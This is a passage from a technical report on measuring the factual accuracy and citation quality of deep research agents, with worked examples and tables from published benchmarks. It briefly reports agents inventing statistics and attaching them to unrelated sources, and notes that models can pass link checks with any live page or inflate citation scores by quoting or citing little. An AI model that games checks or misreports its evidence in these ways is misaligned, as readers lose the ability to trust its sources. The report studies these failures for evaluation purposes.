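| DyDecomp, which seldom splits | 1.7 | 64.7% |

Splitting very finely and hardly splitting at all did about equally badly. DyDecomp's row is only roughly comparable because it used different models from the others. On one set of long answers, it caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. This makes sense, because when a claim covers a whole paragraph, a checker can easily find evidence for most of it and miss the part that is wrong.

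### Judging whole sentences instead

An evaluator can avoid extraction errors by checking whole sentences instead of extracting claims from them. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues label each sentence exactly as it appears, with the full report available as context. If a reliable source contradicts any part of a sentence, the whole sentence counts as contradicted, and if any part remains unresolved, the sentence counts as inconclusive. This keeps every qualifier and causal link, and lets later researchers reuse the labels with whatever splitting method they prefer.

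Splitting claims doesn't always help the checker. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) compared seven automatic checkers with and without splitting. The best one had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on unsplit claims, 73.3% when GPT-4 split them and 72.4% when a purpose-built model did. Some weaker checkers improved slightly with GPT-4's splitting. The test counted a claim as supported only if all its parts were, so one inessential detail that the checker couldn't confirm made the whole claim count as unsupported.

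Grading whole sentences exaggerates errors. A sentence with one wrong date and four correct facts gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout. When Bouchard and colleagues graded biographies written by GPT-4o, 79% of the claims were correct, but only 53% of the sentences were. Part of that gap comes from their rules, which excluded subjective claims but kept every sentence. They also found that two grading models agreed more often about claims than about sentences, probably because it is unclear how to grade a sentence that is partly right.

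For deep research reports, it seems better to give the final label to whole sentences, because much of a report's value lies in how it connects facts. The list of parts is still useful for checking each sentence and recording which part failed. But scoring by sentence penalises agents that pack more into each one, so an evaluator comparing agents should report both sentence-level and part-level scores.

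### Why the number of claims changes the score

The Eastmere sentence about batteries contains two true facts, the five boats and the battery power. The profit is false, and so is the causal claim, since there was no profit to explain. Its score depends entirely on how the evaluator splits it:

| What the evaluator counts | True claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Three facts, without the causal claim | 2 of 3 | 67% |
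| All four claims | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| All four, plus "the service has boats", "one boat is the newest", "batteries store energy" and "2025 is a year" | 6 of 8 | 75% |

Splitting text into smaller claims tends to raise scores because the extra fragments are usually true. When every claim has equal weight, each fragment also counts as much as the claim about the profit.

VeriScore's formula has a further dependence on the count. It combines precision P, the share of extracted claims that a web search supports, with a recall term R that rewards longer answers. If S is the number of supported claims and K is a target number, then

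R = min(S / K, 1) and score = 2PR / (P + R)

For the Eastmere report, seven of the ten claims are true. With a target of 10 and a search that confirms all seven, P and R are both 0.7, and so is the score. If another extractor split every claim in two, 14 of 20 would be true. P would still be 0.7, but R would rise to 1 and the score to 0.82.

Song and colleagues reduce this problem by setting K to the median number of claims extracted from all the answers in the same subject area, so a finer extractor also raises the target. This works within one study, but scores from two studies still aren't comparable if they used different extractors or different definitions of K. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims instead, which lowers the target and so raises recall.

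Nobody has found the correct number of claims to extract. For *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents into facts and revised them several times. Two people who applied the guidelines to the same three documents still disagreed about how finely to split them, and the language models' splits also differed. The test was small, but the paper's own example shows the difficulty, since "The dog was brown and very tall" could count as one fact or two. Evaluators can't settle this, but they can use the same extractor and settings for every report and publish the number of claims alongside the score.

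### Which claims to check

A report may yield several hundred claims, and Huang and colleagues found that checking a single difficult one can take an expert hours. Most evaluators can therefore check only a sample, and how they choose it determines what they can conclude.

An evaluator can estimate the accuracy of a whole report by checking a random sample of its claims. If 32 of 40 claims drawn at random from 400 are correct, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 12 points at 95% confidence. But each claim has only a 10% chance of being in the sample, including the one the report's conclusion depends on.

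Sampling by importance deals with that risk. Huang and colleagues rate each claim from 1 to 5, where 5 is a "backbone claim" without which the main argument collapses. They might use 40% of their checks on claims rated 5, 35% on 4, 20% on 3, 5% on 2, and none on 1. The result shows whether the main argument rests on sound claims. It doesn't give the report's error rate, and it depends on who does the rating. An investor, for example, would rate claims about Eastmere's profit higher than claims about its fares.

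Sampling by risk finds the most errors per hour. An automatic checker first goes through all the claims, and the evaluator then picks a disproportionate number of those it flags as doubtful. This is a sensible way to correct a report before publication, though it tends to miss false claims that the checker does not flag.

Huang and colleagues chose claims by both importance and risk. In their test set, 27% of the agent-written claims were unsupported. Because they deliberately selected claims that were likely to contain errors, this percentage can't be applied to the reports as a whole.

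An evaluator can correct for this by weighting the results. Suppose the automatic checker doubts 100 of a report's 400 claims. The evaluator checks 20 of the doubtful claims and finds 12 errors (60%), then checks 20 of the other 300 and finds two (10%). The raw error rate is 14 out of 40, or 35%. But the doubtful claims make up only a quarter of the report, so the better estimate is

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 10% = 22.5%

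The correction works only if every claim had some chance of being selected. If the evaluator never checks claims rated 1 for importance, no weighting can recover their error rate.

### Why 800 claims can count as 163

To judge an agent instead of a single report, an evaluator needs claims from many reports. Suppose someone checks 40 random claims in each of 20 reports and finds 80% of the 800 correct. The usual formula for the margin of error gives

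1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 800) = 0.028

or about 3 points. That would be right if the 800 claims were independent, but claims from the same report tend to be right or wrong together. They share a topic and often a source, so one outdated page can spoil a dozen of them.

Statisticians express this tendency as a within-report correlation, ρ. It is 0 if knowing whether one claim is right doesn't help predict whether the others in the report are, and 1 if the claims in a report are always all right or all wrong. If 20% of claims are wrong overall, even a correlation of 0.1 means that when one claim in a report is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises from 20% to 28%.

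The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of the estimate. For m claims per report, it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9

Dividing 800 by 4.9 gives about 163, so the 800 checks are only as informative as 163 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 6 points. If two agents scored 80% and 84%, the evaluator couldn't tell which was better, although the difference might have looked real under the simpler formula.

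Spreading the same work over more reports helps a great deal:

| Reports | Claims checked in each | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 4.9 | 163 | 6.1 points |
| 80 | 10 | 1.9 | 421 | 3.8 points |

Checking more claims in the same 20 reports helps much less. However many the evaluator checks, the effective sample can't exceed 20 / 0.1 = 200, so the margin of error can't fall below 5.5 points. That limit applies to conclusions about the agent's reports in general. An evaluator who cares only about those 20 reports could check every claim and have no sampling error.

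Using more reports does take more work, since an expert has to read into each new topic. Evaluators seldom know the correlation in advance, but they can estimate it from a small pilot or use a method that doesn't require it. Huang and colleagues drew 15 reports at random from their set of 15, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference in accuracy between their automatic checker and a competitor. They did this 20,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. Their checker led by 14.7 points, but the range ran from 7.4 to 23.3, even with 621 claims in the test set.

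## Checking whether the cited sources support the claims

An evaluator with a list of claims can open the source cited for each one and check whether the link leads to a real page, whether the page is on the same subject as the claim, whether it supports the whole claim, and whether the source is reliable. A short script can test the links, but a person or a model has to read the page for the other checks.

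In 2021, before deep research agents, Hannah Rashkin and colleagues at Google proposed a test of whether a statement is "attributable to identified sources". A statement passes if an ordinary reader who knows the context would accept it with the words "according to this source" in front. C6 in the Eastmere report passes because "according to the fare list, a single ticket costs €3" is acceptable even though the list is out of date.

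### Recall and precision

Let f(c, R) be 1 if the sources R, read together, fully support claim c, and 0 if they don't. For N claims, each with its own set of cited sources,

recall = [f(c₁, R₁) + f(c₂, R₂) + … + f(c_N, R_N)] / N

The cited sources support six of the ten Eastmere claims (C1 to C6), so citation recall is 6/10, or 60%. C9 and C10 have no citations, so they count as failures. Six of the report's eight citations support their claims, so citation precision is 6/8, or 75%.

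Precision needs an extra rule when a claim has several citations. *Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that writes illustrated technical reports, uses a rule from a 2023 benchmark by Tianyu Gao and colleagues. A citation counts only if all the claim's sources together support the claim. In addition, either the citation must support the claim alone, or the remaining sources must fail to support the claim without it.

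Suppose the Eastmere report said "The service opened in 1998 and runs three routes", and cited a newspaper article for the date, a route map, and a harbour history that mentions neither fact. The article and the map both count, because removing either one would leave part of the claim unsupported. The harbour history doesn't count, so precision is 2/3. Now suppose the report also cites a second article that confirms the date. Neither article supports the whole claim alone, and the date is still supported if the evaluator removes either one, so neither counts. Only the map still counts, and precision falls to 1/4 even though the evidence for the date is stronger.

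Splitting the sentence into two claims solves that problem, but the evaluator must then decide which claims each citation covers. Wyvern's own grounding check applies all of a paragraph's citations to every claim in it. This makes each claim more likely to count as supported, which raises recall. If an evaluator calculates precision the same way, the route map counts as a useless citation for the opening date, and even a perfectly cited paragraph gets a lower precision score.

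Recall can be low because the cited sources don't support the claims or because claims have no citations. *ResearcherBench* (2025) measures these problems separately. Its faithfulness score is the share of cited claims that their sources support, and its "groundedness" score is how much of the text has citations. (Groundedness has a broader meaning in the rest of this report.) For the Eastmere report, these scores are 6/8 and 8/10, and multiplying them gives the recall of 6/10. Wyvern's recall was 74% over all claims but 95% over those with citations, so its main weakness was uncited claims.

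### Invented and dead links

A model can produce a web address that looks right but never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in ten systems' answers to the DeepResearch Bench tasks. When a link failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They took an archived copy as evidence that the page had once existed, and classified links without one as invented.

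| System | Links that failed | Links classified as invented |
|---|---|---|
| Google's deep research agent | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with ordinary web search, combined | 6.8% | 4.8% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary search models do (10.7% against 4.8%), but the difference seems to come from one product, a 2025 version of Google's agent. That agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

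The archive test can also misclassify individual links. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, but a link to a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented, which raises the rates.

Some sites block automated visitors, so a working page can look dead. In a second test, on questions from experts in 32 fields, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations led to Reddit, which limits automated checks. Rao and colleagues opened a few of these links by hand, found that they worked, and counted all the Reddit links as live. GPT-5.1's failure rate was 8.5% by this count, but would have been 26.7% if they had counted the Reddit links as dead.

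Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their citations before answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, but most of those sampled opened in a real browser or were blocked rather than dead. However, a model can pass the check by replacing an invented link with any live page, even one that doesn't support the claim.

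### Pages the evaluator cannot check

An evaluator who opens a cited link may not see what the agent saw, because the page is behind a paywall or has changed. If the ferry company replaced its 2023 fare list with the current one, C6 would go from supported to unsupported even though nobody had edited the report.

How an evaluator counts claims that can't be checked can change the results. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four agents write investment reports on large American companies. They found that cited pages supported 86.0% of the claims by OpenAI's agent and 69.6% of those by Google's. They couldn't verify another 2.9% and 13.1% respectively, because the links were inaccessible, were too general or led to pages that keep changing. If those claims count as failures, OpenAI's agent leads by 16 percentage points. If they are left out, the scores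 become 88.5% and 80.1%, and the lead falls to 8 points. Readers can calculate both versions if the evaluator publishes the share of unchecked claims.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, avoided the problem by comparing claims with the text each agent had retrieved. This is the fairest test of what the agent did, but it requires the agent's logs, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial products. It also doesn't show whether a reader who follows the link today would find the evidence.

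### From the right topic to the right claim

Du and colleagues automated the check on support for DeepResearch Bench, in a procedure called FACT. A language model lists each statement in a report with the link it cites. If two statements with the same link give the same fact, the model keeps only one. A separate service fetches the text of each page, and the model decides whether that text supports the statement. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) writes out the two scores that result. If a report has N_u distinct pairs of statement and link, and the pages support N_s of them, then

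citation accuracy = the average of N_s / N_u over all tasks

effective citations = the average of N_s over all tasks

The Eastmere report has a citation accuracy of 6/8 and six effective citations. C9 and C10 have no links, so they don't affect either score. Averaging by task also gives a short report the same weight as a long one. An agent with 2 of 2 citations supported in one report and 50 of 100 in another would score 75%, although the cited pages supported only 52 of its 102 citations.

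FACT puts all unsupported citations together, whether the page is about something else or just lacks the particular fact. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, separated these cases. They gave 14 models a search tool and 130 research questions, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. These are some of their results:

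| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The three open-source models produced a cited report for 17% to 40% of the questions. Onweller and colleagues call the last column "factual accuracy", but it measures whether the cited page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

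These scores are well below the 78% to 90% that Du and colleagues found for four deep research agents in 2025, but they don't show that citations have become worse. Onweller and colleagues judged whole sentences, so one unsupported detail could make a sentence fail. They also applied a single link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a link meant to support only the final sentence could count as several wrong citations.

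The gap between relevance and support is more informative, because the two checks used the same sentences and links. It suggests that agents usually find a suitable page and then claim more than it supports, an error that readers are unlikely to spot.

### More searching, less support

One might expect an agent that searches more to cite more accurately. Onweller and colleagues tested this by limiting how many tool calls (such as searches) two models could make. The share of claims that the cited pages supported fell as the limit rose:

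| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline 42% drop averages a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6. This average depends heavily on GPT-5.4's result at 150 calls. If the test had stopped at 100, the average drop would have been about 31 points. The paper doesn't report how many citations each percentage is based on, and GPT-5.4 did better in the main comparison (47.7%) than it did in this test at any limit above two calls. The direction of the change is more convincing than its size, since both models declined over most of the range.

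Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. It's also possible that an agent with two searches writes simple sentences that stay close to its few sources, while an agent with 150 searches attempts more ambitious claims. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because the claims weren't held constant. In either case, a long list of sources isn't evidence that the citations are accurate.

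### Several sources, or none

Reports often combine facts from different sources, but FACT judges one link at a time. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that if a claim combines two sources, neither covers the whole claim, so both citations may fail. FACT had given two versions of the paper's research agent different citation accuracy scores, but they scored almost the same (90.5% and 90.4%) with a method that allows for combined sources. Motetti and colleagues' rule handles these claims better than FACT because the judge first reads all the sources together.

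FACT's count of effective citations has the opposite problem. FACT merges repeated facts only when they share a link, so a report that gives three links for one fact can earn three effective citations. As *A Tale of Two Graphs* notes, redundant or low-quality sources can therefore inflate the count.

Many sentences in a report have no citation of their own because an earlier sentence already gave one. Suppose the Eastmere report ended with "The five boats serve three routes", without a link. A strict count of recall would mark this sentence as a failure even though the sources for C2 and C3 support it, while FACT would skip it.

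Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for expert reports, trace such sentences back to their sources. A language model identifies the earlier sentences on which the uncited one depends, and the evaluator checks it against their citations. If C(s) is the set of citations attached to sentence s, and s depends on earlier sentences a and b, the set to check is

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(a) ∪ C(b)

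For the closing sentence about the boats, C(s) is empty, but V(s) contains the sources for C2 and C3. The model sorts claims into six types. Three are then checked: claims with their own citation, those whose citation is earlier in the same section, and those whose citation is in a previous section. The other three types are recaps, statements that need no citation, and claims with no identifiable source.

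C9 and C10 are in this last group, so DEER leaves them out of its support score, which is 6/8 for the original Eastmere report. They lower a separate coverage score, which is 8/10. Reporting only the support score would hide the report's two unsourced claims.

Tracing uncited claims to citations also introduces errors. Han and colleagues compared the citations that the model and humans chose for 131 uncited claims. On average, 71% of the citations chosen by either were chosen by both. Taking every citation from the surrounding sentences captured up to 93% of the right ones, but added many irrelevant ones. The test included only claims that the model had already sorted into the right type, which it often failed to do, so the complete process is less accurate than 71% suggests.

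### Numbers

In the study by Haque and colleagues, cited pages supported numeric claims less often than descriptive ones for all four agents. The gap ranged from about 5 percentage points for OpenAI's agent (84.9% of numeric claims against 89.4% of descriptive ones) to 15 for Perplexity's (73.7% against 88.7%). The exact gaps are uncertain because the reports contained only about four or five descriptive claims each.

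*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that explores document collections and writes reports on what it finds, checks numbers without a language model. A program extracts every number written in digits, converts it to a standard form ($1.5M becomes 1500000) and searches for it in the cited sources. A number scores 1 if it appears in a source cited in the same sentence. It scores 0.8 if the sentence has no citation but a source cited elsewhere in the section contains it, and 0.4 if the sentence cites one source but the number comes from a different source cited in that section. A number that appears in no source usually scores 0. The average of these scores is the report's numeric groundedness.

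The Eastmere report has six numbers in digits: 1998, 2.1 million, €3, 2011, and 2025 twice. If the company's revenue report contains "2025" and none of the sources contains "2011", five of the six score 1, and numeric groundedness is 0.83. The year in the claim that the service made a profit in 2025 scores 1, although the source doesn't support the profit. The program doesn't count the numbers in "three routes" and "five boats" because the report spells them out.

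Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a matching number is weak evidence that a source supports a claim. If a report says that revenue grew by 15% and the source says that the number of users did, the program still counts a match. They therefore also use a language model to judge the whole claim. Another flaw in the scoring is that an invented number scores 0 at first but 0.5 whenever a later section repeats it. Even so, the program is quick and gives the same result every time, which makes it a good way to find figures that no source contains.

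### The reliability of the source

A citation can fully support a claim and still be poor evidence for it. For example, C10 would count as a success for both recall and precision if it linked to an anonymous forum post saying that most Eastmere passengers are commuters.

In DEER, Han and colleagues classify each source by reliability. Academic journals, official statistics and authoritative institutions count as reliable, while personal blogs, social media and unverified forums do not. DEER then calculates the share of used sources that are reliable and also support the text. It also measures whether the citations are spread across many sources or concentrated on a few.

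Judging a source by its type misses some problems. The 2023 fare list came from a reliable publisher but is out of date. A forum post by the ferry's captain might be the best available source on night sailings. Reliability depends on the claim as well as the website, so a single label for each source is only a rough guide.

### Where citation errors begin

A deep research agent often consists of several smaller agents. In a typical design, a searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Facts and links can be lost or altered each time one agent passes material to the next.

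To find where this happens, Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material that particular agent had received. They looked for four kinds of error:

- Hallucination: the notes give the ferry company's revenue, but the orchestrator writes that it made a profit.
- Reliance on uncited input: the orchestrator repeats a sentence from the notes that had no citation.
- Uncited output: the notes cite a source, but the orchestrator drops it.
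- Insufficient citations: the notes combine two sources, but the orchestrator keeps only one.

The search for the source of an error in the final report began with the agent that wrote the sentence. If that agent had handled its input correctly, the search moved back to the agent that supplied the material, and so on until it reached a mistake. A language model made the comparisons, and its verdicts matched human labels for 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

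They applied this method to three open-source systems, using 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a source that didn't contain it. Its RACE score was still competitive with MS-Agent's.

In AI-Q, errors were rare when the searcher copied an extract from one page (3.8%) but common when it summarised several pages together (62.0%). The researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. Yet Hirsch and colleagues attributed 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator, partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reached the report. Their method also makes this result more likely, because it works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invented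 a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator.

The diagnosis still led Hirsch and colleagues to test two simple fixes. They instructed AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation and, separately, gave it extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. On 50 tasks, each change raised recall from about 65% to 70%. Precision rose from 88% to 91% with the instruction and to 94% with the extracts, while RACE scores barely changed. The standard errors for recall were three to four points, so the five-point gains could be partly due to chance.

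### Better scores without better reports

The success of the extracts also suggests that an agent could easily get a high citation score by copying sentences from its sources and linking each one. Precision and recall would be close to 100%, but the user would get quotations instead of an analysis.

A system can also score well on citation accuracy by citing very little. In the tests by Du and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest citation accuracy of any system, 94%, but fewer than 10 effective citations per report. Google's agent was less accurate but had 111. Someone who wants a few dependable facts might prefer Claude, while someone surveying a field would probably choose Google's agent and check more of the links.

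The table shows how changes to the Eastmere report affect its scores. The last column uses Jia and colleagues' scale for whole claims, which gives 1 to a supported claim, 0.5 to a partly supported one, 0.3 to an uncited one and 0 to an unsupported one.

| Version of the report | Recall | Precision | Supported claims | Nomad's claim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 75% | 6 | 0.66 |
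| Links removed from C7 and C8 | 60% | 100% | 6 | 0.72 |
| C7 to C10 deleted | 100% | 100% | 6 | 1.00 |
| Everything except C1 and C2 deleted | 100% | 100% | 2 | 1.00 |

Removing the two bad links gives the report perfect precision and a better claim score, but readers can no longer discover that the sources for C7 and C8 don't support them. Recall doesn't change, which is a good reason to publish it alongside precision. Deleting the unsupported claims improves the report if they are false or nobody needs them, but C7 and C9 are true. Only the number of supported claims distinguishes the six-claim report from the nearly empty one.

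DEER gives points for quantity as well as accuracy. A report needs 136 supported claims, 91 supporting citations and 37 supporting sources to get full marks for quantity. This stops an agent from scoring well with two safe sentences, but it also gives the agent an incentive to add trivial ones.

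## Checking whether the claims are true

C6, the out-of-date ticket price in the Eastmere report, passes every citation check because the cited fare list gives the same price. An evaluator has to consult sources the report doesn't cite to find the error.

### Well-cited falsehoods

Ben Avraham and colleagues built a test from claims like C6. For each of 15 topics, they wrote a true claim and a false one, each with a web page to support it. One true claim is that modern cars using synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000 miles between oil changes. The false version is that drivers must change the oil every 3,000 miles, and its source is a page that repeats this old rule of thumb. The researchers then assembled batches of 15 claims, starting with only true ones and replacing more and more of them with false ones.

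FACT, the citation check from DeepResearch Bench, scored every batch close to 100%. DREAM's factuality check searches the web instead of using the report's citations, and its scores fell at nearly the same rate as the share of true claims.

The line is flat because the researchers picked sources that supported the false claims, and FACT only tests whether a source supports a claim. The experiment shows that a citation score doesn't measure whether claims are true, but it can't show how often real reports contain false claims that their sources support.

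DREAM's falling line wasn't guaranteed, but the claims it tested were easy to check. Many of the false ones are famous myths, such as that the Earth is flat or that people use only 10% of their brains. Plenty of websites debunk these myths, but nobody publishes a rebuttal of an error like an outdated ferry fare. Some of the pairs of true and false claims are also arguable. One supposedly false claim says only that widespread use of electric cars "may increase emissions", which is hard to refute. In another pair, the false claim says that 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity, and the true one says that illegal activity makes up less than 1% of the transaction volume of all cryptocurrencies. These are different quantities, so both figures could be right.

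In real reports, too, citing well and being right seem to be separate skills. When Ben Avraham and colleagues scored three open-source agents, LangChain's scored highest for citations (15.9 out of 100) and lowest for factuality (44.6). The Smolagents agent, which rarely cited anything, scored highest for factuality (58.2). Three agents are too few to establish a pattern, but Min and colleagues found something similar in 2023 in biographies by Perplexity's search product, where citations accompanied 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

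### The steps of a fact check

An independent fact check usually has four steps, and DREAM's version shows why each matters.

The first step is to write a search query, preferably one that doesn't contain the answer. To check a claim that inflation dropped to 2%, DREAM searches for "current inflation rate", because a search for "inflation dropped to 2%" would favour pages that support the claim. For C6, "Eastmere ferry ticket price" is a better query than "Eastmere ferry €3 ticket".

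The second step is to retrieve evidence. DREAM runs several queries for each claim, removes duplicate results and searches the remaining text twice, once for passages that confirm the claim and once for passages that contradict it. With only one search, it might stop after finding the old fare list.

A language model then judges the claim against both sets of passages. Finally, it applies one of four labels: supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable. DREAM does this for the 30 most important claims in a report and calculates

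factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / (supported + partially supported + contradicted)

Unverifiable claims don't appear in the formula, so they neither raise nor lower the score.

### From one encyclopedia to the whole web

Early methods checked claims against a single fixed source. Min and colleagues designed FActScore to test whether a source that readers trust supports a fact, rather than whether the fact is true in general. For biographies, they chose Wikipedia. The automated version finds relevant Wikipedia passages, places them before the claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false.

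Human checkers found that Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies. ChatGPT accepted 82.1% of the same claims when it judged them from memory. With Wikipedia passages to read, it accepted 47.6%, much closer to the human figure.

A fixed source also lets other people repeat the check with the same evidence. But it covers only what its editors chose to include, and few encyclopedias would list the routes of a small ferry company.

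SAFE replaced Wikipedia with Google. A language model writes a query for each fact, reads the snippets that Google displays, searches again if necessary, and decides whether the snippets support the fact. VeriScore simplifies this by using the claim itself as the only query. It collects up to ten results and gives the model their titles, snippets and links. This is quicker, but the query is no longer neutral, and a search for "a single Eastmere ferry ticket costs €3" might well bring up the old fare list first. Annotators working for Song and colleagues found that VeriScore's top result helped to settle the claim 35.6% of the time and the tenth 13.3%.

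A better model can judge the claims without any change to the search. *Only Say What You Know*, for example, runs VeriScore with GPT-5. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead use several judges in *MAD-Fact*. Models with different professional roles look up evidence and debate each claim, and then another model combines their verdicts. The researchers report better results than SAFE. A debate can correct one model's misreading, but it won't help if all the models have read the same outdated page.

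Snippets are a poor match for deep research reports. A snippet can confirm the year a ferry service opened, but a claim that compares the methods of several studies may depend on details spread through each paper. Huang and colleagues designed DeepFact-Eval, an agent that reads whole documents, for such claims. It works as follows:

1. It reads the full report to establish what the claim means in context.
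2. It writes up to five search queries that approach the claim from different directions.
3. It retrieves documents and has a language model summarise each one.
4. It asks follow-up questions about each document, to recover details that the summary omitted.
5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If it doesn't, it can run a second round of searches. Otherwise it gives a verdict and its reasons.

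Huang and colleagues compared it with other checkers on DeepFact-Bench, their set of 621 test claims, most from deep research reports. All the checkers in the table used GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy | Share of supported claims it accepted | Share of accepted claims that were supported | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | Negligible |
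| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |

DeepFact-Eval leads SAFE by 27.5 percentage points. SAFE rejected most of the supported claims because it tends to label claims "unsupported" when its search finds nothing useful. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted almost all claims, including those for which it had found only pages on the same topic.

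About 60% of the test claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been about 60% accurate. SAFE and VeriScore were less accurate than that, but the test didn't suit them. They check small facts, and Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if either method failed to confirm any part of it.

The labels may also favour DeepFact-Eval, because experts revised them after reviewing the verdicts of several agents, including two versions of DeepFact-Eval. It couldn't have influenced the labels in older datasets. There, it agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% in a sample from Factcheck-Bench, but only 55% in a sample from ExpertQA. Huang and colleagues attribute many of these disagreements to mistakes or ambiguities in the datasets.

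Cost is the main obstacle to using this method on everything. Checking a report with 400 claims would cost about $464 one claim at a time, or $84 in groups of ten.

### Turning the labels into a score

If an evaluator checks T claims and finds evidence for S of them, factual precision P is S / T. VeriScore uses a formula that SAFE introduced as F1 at K. It combines P with a recall term R, which is S / K, capped at 1.

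If the search confirms all seven true claims in the Eastmere report, P is 0.7. Raising K from 7 to 14 lowers R from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.58. The same report scores lower because K reflects the evaluator's idea of a sufficient length.

Published scores shift just as much. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for invented content, lists GPT-4 Turbo's scores under SAFE as 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. A reader who saw one score without its K could conclude that the model was nearly perfect or that it had serious problems, depending on which score it was.

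R also measures only how many supported claims a report contains, not whether they are the ones the reader needed, so the name "recall" overstates what it measures. Ning and colleagues give the example of two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One correctly names the Zhuang but gets their population wrong. The other names the Han, who are the majority, and adds three true facts about them. Each answer has one wrong claim out of four, so both have a precision of 75%, although only the first answers the question. Ning and colleagues propose giving more weight to central claims. One of their own labels is disputable, though. They mark the statement that the Zhuang population "exceeds 18 million" as wrong because it exceeds 19 million, but a population above 19 million also exceeds 18 million.

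### Five training methods on one benchmark

Developers also use these scores to train models, by rewarding answers that contain more supported claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five such methods:

- FLAME trains a model to prefer answers with a higher share of supported facts.
- FactAlign does something similar, but also labels individual sentences as good or bad.
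- KnowRL rewards correct answers to short questions and gives a smaller reward for declining to answer.
- FactGRPO rewards long answers for precision, detail and relevance.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, adds that estimate to the prompt, and rewards the model for answering or refusing accordingly.

Amatya and colleagues first repeated each method in its original setting. None of the published results held up in full. FLAME made biographies more factual, but the claim that it did so without making answers less helpful did not replicate. FactAlign's published model beat its starting point by 2.7 points, but a version they trained themselves, without part of the original data, fell by 2.6. FAITH raised precision by 0.33 points on average, compared with 1.20 for the comparable version in its own paper.

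They then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used VeriScore to evaluate its answers to two sets of prompts. One set asked for biographies and the other, Alpaca-Fact, contained more varied factual requests. These are the results for biographies:

| Training method | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision after removing irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
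| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

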